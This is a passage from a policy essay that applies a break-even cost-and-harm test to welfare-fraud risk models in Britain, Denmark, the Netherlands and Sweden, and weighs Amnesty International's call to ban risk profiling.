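This calculation can be applied to the DWP's Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit. Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the reviews at first delivered a return of about seven to one, then corrected this to say that the department had initially expected that return. If that expectation was right and a fifth of reviews find a problem, as in 2024–25, then pR is 7C and the break-even harm is 6C / 0.8, or seven and a half times the cost of a review. If a review costs £100, the programme is worthwhile unless the average wrong review does more than £750 of harm. A request for bank statements probably does much less harm than that, but months without payment would do far more.

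The programme has saved an estimated £581 million over three years, more than the £525 million the department expected, according to the National Audit Office. This suggests a substantial return, but the total doesn't show whether the least promising reviews were worth making.

The British advances model is a closer call. DWP says the model directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years through about 7,000 rejected requests, or at most about £714 each. If a check costs £21, roughly what the department pays councils for a housing benefit review, and a wrong flag does £50 of harm, the threshold is 71 / 764, or about 9%. With a lift of 2.9, the model's flags meet that threshold only if more than about 3% of all advance requests are fraudulent. The department has not measured that share.

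If C is €300 and H is €500, we can apply the rule to Denmark's hit rates to calculate how much an average successful case has to bring in for the checks to break even.

| Model | Share of opened cases with a reduction | Break-even sum per successful case |
|---|---|---|
| Really Single | 46% | €1,230 |
| Parental leave checks | 35% | €1,800 |
| Model Abroad | 10% | €7,300 |

Model Abroad could still be worth using on this measure, because a pension paid for years to someone who has left the country may well exceed €7,300. The Danish figures give the number of successful cases but not the amounts, so outsiders can't finish the calculation.

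### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that a check harms only people with correct claims. But a mother who made an honest mistake goes through the same interview and wait. If every check causes €500 of harm, the threshold becomes (C + H) / R, or 40%.

It also uses one value of H for everybody. Someone with savings can get through a suspension that would make another person lose her home. If H is €1,500 for a claimant with no savings, her threshold is 1,800 / 3,500, or 51%. This is a reason to check poorer claimants only on stronger evidence, but many models give them higher scores. An agency can act on this without estimating H for each person by continuing to pay benefits during the check, which lowers H for everyone, especially for people with no savings.

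The formula leaves out the people whom a model scores but nobody investigates. Suppose that the three Danish models scored a million people, and that combining their records to do so harmed each person by the equivalent of one euro. That would add about €1,180 to the cost of each of the 850 cases opened, more than C and H together. One euro is an arbitrary figure, and some people won't mind being scored. The calculation only shows that a small harm to everyone can outweigh a large harm to the few who are checked.

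Some of the money counted as recovered may not have been owed. The case of the Danish woman with the Facebook posts would have added €1,650 to R until the appeals board overturned the decision, but it should be counted under H.

The test also omits factors that favour the agencies. Checks may deter people from making false claims, which would raise R, but the results of individual cases don't show this effect. Random checks will usually fail the test because the average claim is unlikely to be irregular, but they let the agency estimate the base rate it needs to apply the test to other claims.

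The rule also doesn't account for rights or for how the burden is shared. Suppose foreign nationals exceed the threshold six times as often as citizens. The total may be positive even though nearly all the harm falls on one small group whose members are checked repeatedly. Discrimination law may forbid this even if every check satisfies the rule. An agency should therefore treat the rule as a minimum. Checks that fail it are wasteful by the agency's own standards, and the rest must still be lawful and fairly distributed.

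### How courts and governments have decided

In 2020, a Dutch court weighed the whole SyRI system against the right to privacy. SyRI let the tax authority, the police, benefit agencies and municipalities link their data to look for fraud. A separate body, the Information Bureau, replaced names with codes and compared the linked records with a risk model. It then restored the identifying details of the suspicious cases and sent them to the Ministry of Social Affairs, which examined them further. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data. The government published a few examples of risk indicators, such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, but kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method of examination secret.

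*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that six organisations, including a large trade union, sued over SyRI. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. It struck down the legislation because the law did not fairly balance that aim against privacy. The court also criticised the lack of transparency. The state had not explained the secret parts of the system, even to the judges.

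Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the direct effect of the SyRI ruling limited, because it depends on the circumstances of that system and offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general. Dutch agencies have continued to select files by risk. The main practical lesson is that a state that hides its model has trouble showing that the intrusion is justified.

Sweden's data protection authority closed its 2025 inquiry into Försäkringskassan's model without a ruling because the model was no longer in use. In November 2024, Försäkringskassan had told Computer Weekly that the system fully complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to the benefit would get it whether or not the model flagged them. No authority has decided whether the system complied with the law, and the assurance about payment leaves out how long flagged people wait while they are investigated.

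The agency now relies on absence data from employers instead, and other countries can learn more from this approach. Under the rule, a parent whose employer reports that she worked on a day she claimed has a much higher p than a parent who merely resembles past cases. The check can also be cheaper and milder, perhaps one question about one date. Absence data won't catch everything, though, so Försäkringskassan would need to keep its random checks to measure how much it misses.

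The British government has chosen to expand its checks. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer published by UK Parliament gives none of these figures, but states that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because the advances model marks requests that staff then examine.

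Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on a live test of a model that helps choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The department said that staff would make all the decisions. The harm in the formula depends on what happens to the claimant, so stopped payments count the same in a review as in a fraud investigation, even though the department can consistently distinguish the two. The department also plans to add up to 3,000 counter-fraud staff and aims to save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31. That figure is gross, so it excludes the cost of the checks and any harm they do.

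The department's own fairness analysis gives reason for caution about the new model. In February 2024 the department assessed a model that vetted Universal Credit payments. This was probably the advances model, since the National Audit Office counted only one model in use the following year. According to Computer Weekly, the analysis found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The campaign group Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom of information law.

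In an answer from before the summer of 2024, republished by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that screening the models for bias had not identified any areas of concern. The answer may predate the February analysis or refer to an earlier test. Statistical significance doesn't show how large the differences were or which groups they disadvantaged. Before using the new model beyond a test, the department could publish its selection rate and hit rate for each group, with margins of error.

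### Should governments ban risk scores?

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. The ban would cover simple rules as well as trained models, even when a human makes the final decision. The report makes three main arguments, some stronger than others.

Amnesty argues first that nobody can measure fraud well enough to predict it, so developers use honest mistakes as a stand-in. The Swedish two-day rule and Rotterdam's labels support this. But an agency can avoid the problem by predicting irregularities and calling them that, and it can then test the predictions on a random sample. Amnesty considers using random samples as ground truth for risk profiles a mistaken fix. Caseworkers' judgements can skew a random sample too, but blind review reduces that problem, which is a reason to test more rigorously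 before giving up on prediction.

The second argument, that governments have published very little evidence that these systems work, is fair. Udbetaling Danmark did not document its evaluations, and the DWP can't say how common fraudulent advances are. Amnesty International goes further in its press release, calling the tools "consistently inaccurate". Most flags in most of these systems are wrong, but several models, including Rotterdam's, did better than chance. A model can do better than random selection and still fail the threshold, so critics don't need to show that prediction is worthless.

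The third argument, that discrimination is built into risk profiling, is the hardest for agencies to answer. Data about people reflect how institutions have treated them, and no adjustment in Amsterdam closed the gaps between groups for long. Agencies can reply that people make mistakes at different rates for ordinary reasons, such as irregular wages, and that checks have to go where mistakes are more common. That reply is somewhat convincing for a model that uses wage changes, but much less so for one that prioritizes checks on people with ties outside Europe.

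The agencies' best argument is that they can't check everyone, so if they stop using models they will still have to choose whom to check. In Amsterdam, the caseworkers who chose by hand wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. In Denmark, about 70% of the control team's cases already come from other sources, such as neighbours and public authorities, and a ban would leave those in place. Amnesty also objects to constant reassessments and anonymous reports, but a government that adopted only the ban would keep them.

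The effect of a ban on risk profiling would depend largely on how it defined the term. Amnesty defines it as selecting people mainly on the basis of group probabilities, without concrete signs in their own behaviour. Under that definition, Sweden's use of absence data would probably remain lawful, because a payroll record that contradicts a declaration is a concrete sign. The Dutch criterion that picks out applicants who own the home they claim to rent would probably also remain lawful, but "Really Single" would be banned.

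An agency with good registers might therefore lose little from a ban when it checks wages and absences. Undeclared partners are harder to detect because no register records them. An agency can look for them by scoring households, following tips or checking at random, but the Danish figures give results only for scoring.
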